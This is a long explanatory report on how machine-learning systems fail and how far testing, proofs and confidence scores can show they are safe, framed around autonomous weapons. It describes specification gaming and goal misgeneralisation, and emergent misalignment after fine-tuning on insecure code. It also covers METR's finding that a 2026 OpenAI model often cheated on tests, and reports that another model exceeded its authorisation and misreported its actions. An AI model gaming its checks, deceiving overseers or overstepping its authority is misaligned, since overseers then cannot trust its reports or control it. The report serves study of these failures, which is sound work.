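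This is called specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and based the reward on the height of the red block's underside. The arm learned to flip the red block over instead, which left its underside facing up. In a boat-racing game, developers added points for hitting green blocks along the course, to guide the boat towards the finish. The boat learned to go in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

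Gaming a target does not require cunning. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and a clumsy robot arm will probably flip a block by accident long before it stacks one.

The Lego researchers could also require the red block to be the right way up and directly above the blue one, but they have to think of each condition, and it is easy to miss one. Alternatively, people could judge the results. In an experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, people watched a simulated robot hand through a camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. Because the reward depended on what the judges could see, the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping.

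Developers often want surprising solutions. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, it played a move that astonished experts and turned out to be pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues know of no objective way to separate such discoveries from loopholes, such as flipping a block to earn a reward meant for stacking it. They also warn that a better training algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed. A reward that worked well for an old system may therefore fail when developers use it to train a more capable one.

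### A correct reward and a wrong goal

Even a reward without loopholes can produce the wrong behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points (10 of them), so the player can score only by doing what the designers want.

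The researchers trained an agent, a neural network that takes the screen image as input and outputs moves, on 100,000 automatically generated levels. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. For the test, they put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still ran, jumped and dodged competently, but it generally went past the coin to the end of the level.

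Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new setting but behaves as if it were collecting a different reward. "Goal" here describes a pattern of behaviour and does not imply that the network wants anything.

The arithmetic of training shows why the reward could not prevent this. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters after each attempt at a level:

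θ(new) = θ(old) + η · R(τ) · ∇ log p(τ; θ)

Here τ (tau) is the attempt, meaning everything the agent saw and did. R(τ) is the reward it earned, and p(τ; θ) is the probability of that attempt with the current parameters. The update makes rewarded attempts more likely. Suppose a different reward, R′, pays 10 points for reaching the right-hand end. In training, the coin was always at that end, so R(τ) = R′(τ) for every attempt. Substituting R′ for R would leave every number in the calculation unchanged. Langosco and colleagues used a more elaborate update rule, but it too uses the reward only as numbers from training levels.

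A developer who wanted an agent to collect coins would therefore have produced the same agent as one who wanted it to run to the right. The rewards fitted both goals equally well, so the outcome depended on which behaviour was easier for this network to learn with this training method, and that was apparently running right. This is another case of underspecification, here of the goal the agent pursues.

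The failure rate is easy to misread. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels, and the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. That might look like a mediocre coin collector. But a crude program that chose randomly among three ways of moving right got the coin in 55.50 per cent, because the coin is often on the way. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. (The paper presents a proprietary remedy, which raised the figure to 71.70 per cent, and its lead author worked for an AI company.)

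Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right. They made the wall passable, and the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached it. During training, a second part of the system, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, before it went through. Both parts had learned from the same rewards, but the part that chose the agent's moves favoured going right and the critic favoured the wall, with neither favouring the coin.

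In another game, an agent learned to pursue keys as if they were the reward. It was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent needed every key to maximise its reward. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

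Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. A similar change was less effective in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, because the agent kept heading for the usual corner until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large area. In both games, the researchers knew which coincidence to remove because they had created it.

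### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Training can also change behaviour that developers did not intend to change. Companies often fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it a little further on examples of a particular task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security weakness, without any warning about it. They expected the resulting model to write insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to programming. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and in a Qwen model built for coding, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

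Betley's team trained two sets of control models. One set learned from the same requests, answered with secure code. The other learned from the insecure code, but the requests asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither set showed the broad effect in the original tests. Since the second set was trained on the same insecure code, the code alone could not explain the effect. The researchers suggested that adding a weakness nobody requested implies bad intentions, whereas providing a requested one does not.

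Later work complicates this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that about 2 to 5 per cent of answers were harmful after training on insecure code, while the original model gave no harmful answers. However, two runs with the "teaching" data gave 6 and 7 per cent. The estimates are very uncertain, and several of the ranges for insecure code include zero. Dubiński and colleagues may have found part of the explanation. Their GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching data gave almost no harmful answers to plain questions, but 7.1 per cent of answers were harmful when the question came with a note about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

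Training on bad advice can have the same effect as training on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set of bad advice led to harmful answers on other topics, while the matching sets of good advice did not. When the researchers asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. They got similar results from reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. When they rewarded exploiting loopholes in real coding tasks, they found no broad effect, but deception and sabotage of oversight increased. Specification gaming in training may therefore change a model's behaviour beyond the task it gamed.

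Wang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside the model that they called a "toxic persona", which is most active on text from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned versions suppressed them. On this view, training on bad advice strengthens a character that the model had already learned to imitate from its original training text. After training a model on insecure code, the team removed the effect in their tests by training it further on some 200 examples of harmless answers.

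Other repairs can hide the effect rather than remove it. Dubiński and colleagues mixed ordinary helpful conversations into the insecure code used for training. Even when the mixture was 90 per cent insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary test questions, but the rate was 25 per cent when it was told to write its answer inside a piece of Python code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were poisonous recipes, all of them for fish. The resulting model gave no harmful answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were harmful when the trip was a fishing trip. Training on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code worked much better than mixing. It left a rate of 0.41 per cent in the Python format, though ordinary test questions would have missed most of that too.

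Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists three families of explanation: a harmful persona, the intentions that the training examples imply, and properties of the training process. The evidence for each comes from different models and data, so nobody has yet tested them against one another. The paper also reports that models with similar overall rates of harmful answers can differ greatly in the kinds of harm, such as how much they deceive or discriminate. The rates depend heavily on the test questions, the language model that grades the answers, and the threshold for counting an answer as harmful.

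In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation and argue that developers can predict the effect. Before fine-tuning, they fed the training examples and a set of test prompts into the original model and recorded its internal activity. They measured how far the activity for each test prompt was from the average for the training examples. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. The average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. This figure comes from the layer of each network where the correlation was strongest, so it somewhat overstates how well the method would work in use, but many other layers showed the same pattern.

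The format of the training examples mattered as well. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced the effect by about half on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect fragile. Its models at first seemed to recover after very few good examples, but the apparent recovery depended largely on the length of the answers.

These results suggest that developers can predict some side effects of training. A developer who has the training data and a list of likely prompts can estimate which prompts are most likely to produce harmful answers. But the developer must first know to look for such answers, and before 2025 few people would have checked a coding assistant for praise of Nazis.

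### Two OpenAI models in 2026

Specification gaming was still common in the language-model agents of 2026. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that it can complete half the time. But the model often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and it detected more of this than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

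| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The behaviour fits the definition of specification gaming, but it took place during a test, and METR does not trace it to any particular reward in training. METR also says that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

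METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, because more serious problems would probably come to light too. If later models showed much less of it, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection, and it says outside testers cannot tell whether they had without deep access to a company's internal systems. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

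In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model sometimes exceeded its authorisation without checking back and did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model was better at persisting with hard tasks. Such persistence might also make an agent more likely to overstep its instructions, but none of the reports shows that this happened.

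Little public evidence is available on Astra. It did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report did not name the evaluations, and the news accounts give no failure rates. The case is also evidence that testing can work, since OpenAI found the problem before releasing the model to customers.

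### Rewarding confirmed hits

The following example is invented. A contractor uses reinforcement learning to train a munition to choose and attack military vehicles. It earns one point for each confirmed hit. Confirmation comes from a camera on a second drone, which reports a hit when it sees a vehicle burning. The average reward per attack is:

P(hit) × P(confirmed | hit) + P(no hit) × P(confirmed | no hit)

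P means probability, the bar means "given", and a "hit" is a hit on a military vehicle. Suppose the system tries two tactics during training. The first is to attack armoured vehicles under trees. Of 100 attacks, 60 hit a military vehicle, and the camera confirms 70 per cent of those hits because branches hide the rest. The other 40 attacks mostly strike bare ground, and the camera wrongly confirms a hit in 5 per cent of them. The reward is 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.44.

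The second tactic is to attack lorries on open roads. Only 30 attacks in 100 hit a military vehicle, and the camera confirms 90 per cent of those. The other 70 hit civilian lorries, and the camera confirms half of those because they also burn. The reward is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.62. Training will favour the second tactic, although it hits half as many military vehicles and many more civilian ones.

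Testing the camera beforehand might not have revealed the problem. If the contractor had tested it on attacks under trees, 42 of every 44 confirmations would have been genuine, compared with only 27 of every 62 on open roads. The camera's reliability depends on which attacks the munition makes, and training pushes the munition towards the attacks the camera confirms most often, whether or not the confirmations are genuine.

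Suppose the contractor replaces the camera with inspectors, who examine every wreck on the test range and never make a mistake. The reward is now correct, but goal misgeneralisation is still possible. Perhaps every military vehicle on the range has its engine running, while the civilian cars no longer run and have cold engines. A munition that attacks warm engines will get a perfect score on the range, but in a town it would attack buses. Adding a heavy penalty for hitting civilians would not change this, because the munition never hits any on the range.

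The two failures would look different to a headquarters that counted confirmed hits. With the faulty camera, the count would stay high while the munition destroyed civilian lorries. With the munition that attacks warm engines, an accurate count would fall, but getting one would require inspectors to reach the wrecks during a war. If the army relied on the camera instead, burning buses might count as successes. The first failure needs a better way of confirming hits, and the second needs more varied training scenes, like the 2 per cent of CoinRun levels with a randomly placed coin.

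The experiments described here involved video games, simulated robots and language models, not fielded weapons. A weapon with a frozen vehicle classifier cannot learn to exploit a camera during use. But its developers can produce a similar result themselves by trying several versions in the field and keeping the one with the most confirmed hits, which will be the one that attacks lorries on open roads.

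## How much can tests, proofs and confidence scores establish in advance?

An army buying the contractor's munition will want to know beforehand how often it attacks the wrong vehicle. The simplest way to find out is to run trials and count the mistakes. Even if the trials produce none, the error rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could be.

### Counting clean trials

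If the munition makes a mistake with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When some value of p would make a clean run very unlikely, statisticians rule that value out. They commonly draw the line at 5 per cent, so the highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a mistake, the army can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the munition makes fewer than 1 mistake in 1,000. If there were a single mistake, the same claim would require about 4,700 trials.

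The rule assumes independent trials. A drone that films 30 vehicles for a few seconds each can produce 3,000 images, but the hundred images of each vehicle are nearly identical. The evidence is then closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and for 30 trials the rule gives 3/30, or 10 per cent.

The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose that 5 per cent of real cases come from conditions that the trials left out, such as dust storms, and that the munition is wrong in 20 per cent of those. If its error rate everywhere else is 1 in 1,000, the overall rate is:

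0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01095

That is about 1.1 per cent, eleven times the rate the trials supported. Nearly all of it comes from the dust storms, so another 30,000 fair-weather trials without a mistake would barely change it. Three hundred trials drawn at random from real use would have had a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one mistake.

Testers cannot draw trials at random from a war that has not begun, so they list the conditions they expect and test the system in each combination. Five kinds of weather, four of terrain, three camera heights and ten types of vehicle already make 600 combinations, and 3,000 trials of each would come to 1.8 million. The tests also leave out any condition that nobody thought to list, such as a dust storm.

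### Failure rates too low to measure

Aircraft software has to meet much stricter standards than 1 in 1,000. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

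Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement may not get developers to a one-in-a-billion probability of failure any sooner. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

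Systems that seldom act can be tested to the same standard in less time. If a program handles one input a month and testers can try one every tenth of a second, the testing takes 16 days. An image classifier can go through stored photographs about that fast. But as Butler and Finelli point out, testers must also determine whether each answer is right, and for the vehicle classifier that means knowing what was in each lorry.

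Few people would expect a munition to meet the one-in-a-billion standard, which human soldiers do not meet either. Testers can measure an error rate of 1 in 1,000 if they have pictures representative of real use. For weapons, then, it is often harder to ensure that trials resemble real use than to run enough of them.

Adding more classifiers does not easily solve the problem. If three classifiers are each wrong in 3 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together in about 3 cases out of 100,000. Butler and Finelli found no good grounds for assuming such independence, even among programs written by separate teams. D'Amour's 50 image recognisers all lost much of their accuracy on the same pixelated pictures, which is evidence against independence in learned systems.

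The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. According to *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years.

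Ten years later, the smaller of those distances no longer looks impossible. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, reports over 220 million miles up to the end of March 2026 and more than 4 million further miles every week. At that rate it would have passed 275 million around the beginning of July. However, those 275 million miles have to be free of deaths, and Waymo's update does not count deaths separately from serious injuries. The evidence on more common harms is stronger. By the company's own count, its cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same places, or roughly 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 50. Local figures are weaker evidence. In Atlanta, Waymo had no such crashes in 5.4 million miles, when human drivers would have had about 1.2, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have had about a 30 per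 cent chance of that record.

Waymo gathered much of this evidence while carrying passengers. An army that did the same would have to gather its evidence by attacking real vehicles and then inspecting the wrecks.

Testers start with some knowledge of a system, though. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage, although nobody would build one without precautions that justify some confidence beforehand. Suppose engineers think there is a 90 per cent chance that a classifier's error rate is 1 in 10,000 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 100. After 300 trials without an error, the probability of the worse rate falls to about 0.6 per cent. If they had started with even odds, it would be about 5 per cent. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* adds that strong claims remain hard to prove.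 Engineers get little of their initial confidence in a trained classifier from reading its parameters.

### Proving a property for every input

A mathematical proof can cover a whole region of inputs at once, including those nobody has tried. The verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, has to establish a statement of this form:

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds

X is the region of inputs, f is the network and ψ (psi) is the property that its output should have. The verifier checks whether the output has ψ for every input in X. If it doesn't, some input in X is a counterexample, and the verifier can return it to the developers.

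For the simplest vehicle model, the weighted sum of 150,528 numbers, one line of arithmetic can prove that small changes to a picture won't change its label. Each parameter was about 0.01 in size, and the total for a picture of a tank was 3, with anything above 0 counting as "military". If no number in the picture changes by more than ε (epsilon), the total can change by at most 150,528 × 0.01 × ε, or about 1,505ε. This is less than 3 when ε is below about 0.002, so the label cannot change. The proof covers infinitely many pictures, but the original is the only one that an ordinary image file can store, because such files record each number in steps of about 0.004.

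Verifiers call this property local robustness. It means that every picture within a distance ε of a given picture gets the same label. It is harder to prove for a real network, because the network's units do more than add. A common type, the ReLU, computes max(0, x), so it is either on, passing along a positive total, or off, turning a negative total into zero. Once it is fixed which units are on, standard software can quickly solve the linear problem that remains, but n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off.

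In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues found a way to avoid trying most of the combinations. They tested it on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. The prototype had 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations per network, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Each network takes five numbers, for the distance, direction, heading and speed of another aircraft (the intruder) and the speed of its own aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to strong turns left and right. Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a fault could still lie between those cases.

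The Reluplex algorithm lets units break the max(0, x) rule temporarily and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when repairs to a unit keep failing. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the state of all the others. The table shows the results for seven of the ten main properties. The algorithm proved the other three, each on a single network.

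| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice in similar conditions | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| No "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks |
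| "Strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | Proved for 1 network |
| No strong turn if the vertical separation is large | No answer in time for 1 network |
| After "weak left", with large vertical separation, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 network |

The last result exposed a real fault, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. But Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour behind the 35 failures in the second row was later judged acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. In that case the engineers had specified a property that they did not need. The researchers kept rounding errors small, but say that their arithmetic does not strictly guarantee correct results.

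Such proofs can take a long time. Those in the first row needed four and a half days of computing, and there is a reason to expect trouble with larger networks. Katz and colleagues state that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a counterexample is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The proof of this, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain, starts from a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a whole list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C". A small piece of network can compute each condition. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the piece for this one is:

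1 − max(0, 1 − A − B − (1 − C))

This piece outputs 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. Extra units can force A, B and C to be exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that could always tell quickly whether all the pieces can output 1 together would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

Many verifiers save time by calculating a range for each output instead of its exact values. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example with two inputs between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next adds those two results. The answer is always twice the first input, so it lies between −2 and 2. A verifier that tracks the ranges of the sum and the difference separately gets −4 to 4. If the safe limit is 3, it cannot confirm that the network is safe, even though the output never exceeds 2. The verifier must then split the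 input region into smaller parts, and in the worst case the number of parts grows exponentially.

### The largest networks

Verification has advanced considerably since 2017, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call it an open problem. The largest network in their competition was VGG16, an image recogniser with 138 million parameters, which accounted for 18 of the 3,618 problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, explain that the VGG16 problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole picture. A proof about a single pixel would therefore establish little about the network's general behaviour. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a complete proof for one problem on a smaller recogniser,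 one of a pair that the competition lists at 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The two image-recognising transformers in the competition have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because their designers kept them shallow and narrow enough to verify. They label about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly. Large language models can have millions of times as many parameters.

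Verification tools usually analyse a mathematical description of the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines verifiers that check the program that runs, including its rounding. It reports that networks of 64 to 512 neurons are at the upper limit of what these verifiers can handle.

Verifiers can also be wrong, so a buyer who relies on a proof also relies on the program that produced it. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. In 2026 the organisers tightened their checks on counterexamples, because rounding could make two contradictory answers both look correct. The developers of the second-placed tool, vibecheck, built it in two months, with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, doing most of the work.

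### Properties that nobody can write down

A proof also requires someone to state the property in terms of the network's inputs, a difficulty that faster computers would not remove. That was possible for the aircraft networks because distance, angle and speed are numbers. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) mentions fairness, meaning that a network ignores sensitive features when it assigns credit or jobs. This property can be stated if the sensitive features are separate inputs. "Is a civilian" is not an input to the vehicle classifier, and nobody can define it as a pattern in the 150,528 numbers the classifier receives.

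Local robustness is easy to specify, but it requires only that the network's answers for nearly identical pictures agree, not that they are correct. If the classifier labels a food lorry "military", a proof of local robustness for that picture shows that the classifier will make the same mistake on every nearly identical one.

Kaulen and colleagues describe a partial way around this for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A second network generates the images from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and angle and two for changes in the surroundings. Joined together, the two form one network with four inputs, so engineers can state a property in terms of where the aircraft is. The proof then covers every image the second network can generate, but it does not cover a real taxiway that looks different from those images.

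Proofs are more useful for the parts of a weapon that work with measured quantities, such as a hand-written rule that blocks an attack outside certain coordinates. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, points out that a system's hardware and software limit what it can do, even if its behaviour within those limits is unpredictable. A munition with fuel for 20 kilometres will not hit anything 50 kilometres away, whatever its classifier outputs.

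### What a score of 90 per cent means

The classifier gives a score with every label, and an operator might use it to decide which labels to trust. That works if the scores are calibrated, meaning that the classifier is right 90 per cent of the time when its score is 90 per cent, and likewise for every other score:

P(label is correct | score = s) = s

Developers check this on held-out photographs by grouping similar scores and counting how many labels in each group are correct. Networks are often overconfident, and a common correction is to divide the total by a constant T before converting it into a probability. For example, a total of 3 converts to 95 per cent, but dividing it by T = 2 gives 1.5, which converts to 82 per cent. Developers choose the T that makes scores on the held-out photographs most accurate, so the correction is reliable only to the extent that those photographs resemble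 the ones the classifier will process in use.

Calibration can fail even if every vehicle looks exactly as it did in testing. Suppose the test included 1,000 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles, and 100 of them scored 90 per cent for "military". If the scores were calibrated, 90 of those were military and 10 were civilian. In a town with 1,000 military vehicles and 19,000 civilian ones of the same kinds, the classifier would give that score to 90 military vehicles and about 190 civilian ones, so only 32 per cent of the vehicles with that score would be military. At a score of 95 per cent, the threshold at which the contractor's munition attacks, half would be civilian.

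An army that knew the proportions in the town could use the same arithmetic to correct the scores, but not if the vehicles also looked different, as the missiles did in the case of the Air Force's overconfident recogniser.

### A guarantee that works for any model

Conformal prediction is a way of attaching a guarantee to a model's answers without knowing how the model works. The contractor takes, say, 999 labelled photographs that played no part in training. For each one it records an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. It sorts these scores and takes the 950th smallest as a cutoff. For a new photograph, the program lists every label whose error score would be at or below the cutoff. The list can contain "military", "civilian", both or neither. The guarantee is:

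P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

X is the new photograph, Y is its correct label, C(X) is the list, and α (alpha) is the error rate the contractor chose, here 5 per cent. The proof assumes that the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 999. Its error score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 950 smallest, in which case the correct label is on the list.

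The argument does not depend on how the model works internally, so it applies to networks of any size. One team in the verification competition therefore uses conformal prediction on larger networks, though Ladner and colleagues note that the method gives only probabilistic guarantees.

The guarantee depends entirely on the assumption that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. If 5 per cent of the photographs were taken in dust storms and the list is always wrong for those, the guarantee drops to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. If all the photographs come from a new source, there is no guarantee.

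Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all photographs, but an army needs to know the error rate among those that lead to an attack. Out of 1,000 vehicles, the lists may omit the correct label for 50. Suppose the munition attacks only when the list contains just "military", and it attacks 100 times. All 50 errors could be among those 100 attacks. The contractor can improve on this by using only civilian vehicles to set a separate cutoff, so that at most 5 per cent of them get a list without "civilian". In the town with 19,000 civilian vehicles, that would still permit 950 attacks on them.

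### Warnings about unfamiliar pictures

A weapon could also be designed to hold its fire when a picture looks unlike anything in its training data. One kind of detector compares the network's internal activity on the new picture with its activity on the training pictures, and raises an alarm if the two differ too much.

Suppose such a detector raises an alarm for 95 per cent of the dust-storm pictures from the earlier example and for 5 per cent of ordinary ones. Out of 1,000 pictures, 50 show dust storms and 950 do not, so the detector will raise about 48 true alarms and 48 false ones. An operator may find so many false alarms tiresome, but the detector is well worth having because the error rate among the pictures that pass will be about 0.15 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent without it.

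Testers needed pictures of dust storms, however, to arrive at the figure of 95 per cent. The rate for a kind of picture that nobody has collected could be anything. Pictures of some new kind of vehicle might all fall within the range that the detector accepts as familiar, whatever that range is. Only a detector that raised an alarm at everything except its own training pictures could rule this out, and such a detector would be useless. Developers therefore have to assume something about how new cases will differ from old ones.

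A bus full of soldiers and a bus full of schoolchildren can look identical from above, and when they do, no detector that works from the image alone can tell them apart. A detector that relies on the classifier's internal activity may also miss differences that the classifier misses. If the network hardly responds to the difference between a cardboard box and a box with two Marines under it, the detector will measure only a small distance and raise no alarm.

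### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Their simplest tool is a heat map, which marks the parts of a picture that most affect the score. For the pneumonia detector, a heat map could highlight the hospital's metal token, and a reviewer would know at once that something was wrong.

A bright spot on a heat map is a reason to run an experiment. If the map for the vehicle classifier highlights neighbouring lorries, the reviewer can paint them out of 500 photographs and count how many labels change. If 150 do, the classifier relies on convoys. A heat map that highlights a tank's tracks is only weak evidence in the classifier's favour, because the network may be responding to the mud around them.

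Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a pattern of activity inside a language model, as Wang and colleagues did with the "toxic persona". Their results are good evidence that the pattern contributes to harmful answers, and a reviewer could check later versions of the model for it. But the researchers looked for it after the model had given such answers. A reviewer who finds no toxic persona has ruled out one known cause, and the network may still contain others that nobody has described.

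As of 2026, interpretability can help a reviewer find faults that the test pictures missed and explain faults that have already appeared. Its value depends on the reviewer describing the internal patterns correctly, which requires experiments like the one with the painted-out lorries. It does not supply an error rate and cannot show that a large network is free of faults. Asking a language model to explain its answer is no substitute, because the explanation is also a product of its training and may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

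### Military trials

The United States tests weapons in two ways. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its specification. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it in conditions meant to resemble combat. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which is independent of the people buying the weapon, oversees the operational tests of major programmes and reports to Congress.

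Operational trials come closest to answering what an army wants to know, but they are expensive. By the rule of three, 30 live shots without a mistake support the conclusion that the error rate is below about 10 per cent. Testers can add thousands of runs in simulators and on recorded images, but it is less certain how closely these resemble a war. Testers also have to limit how often developers adjust the system between trials at the same site, to avoid the over-tuning that Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe.

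The Pentagon directive that defines autonomous weapons requires realistic operational testing, and it says that changes to a system, for example through machine learning, may make it necessary to test again. Retesting is sensible for a classifier that developers retrain, since two versions with the same test score can behave differently. But repeating field trials costs far more than rerunning the classifier on stored photographs, so an army that updates its classifier every month will probably rely mostly on the photographs.

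In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. His memorandum cited a review that had found redundant functions there. The armed services' own test agencies still run the trials, but the office now has fewer people to check whether test plans omit conditions such as dust storms.

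## What must a weapons review foresee, and where does machine learning make that hard?

Before an army uses the contractor's munition, its government must decide whether the weapon is lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires this of every state that has joined the treaty. According to the text reproduced by the ICRC, the duty begins when a state starts to study or develop a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", and also applies when it buys or adopts one. The state must determine whether using the weapon would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other international law that applies to that state.

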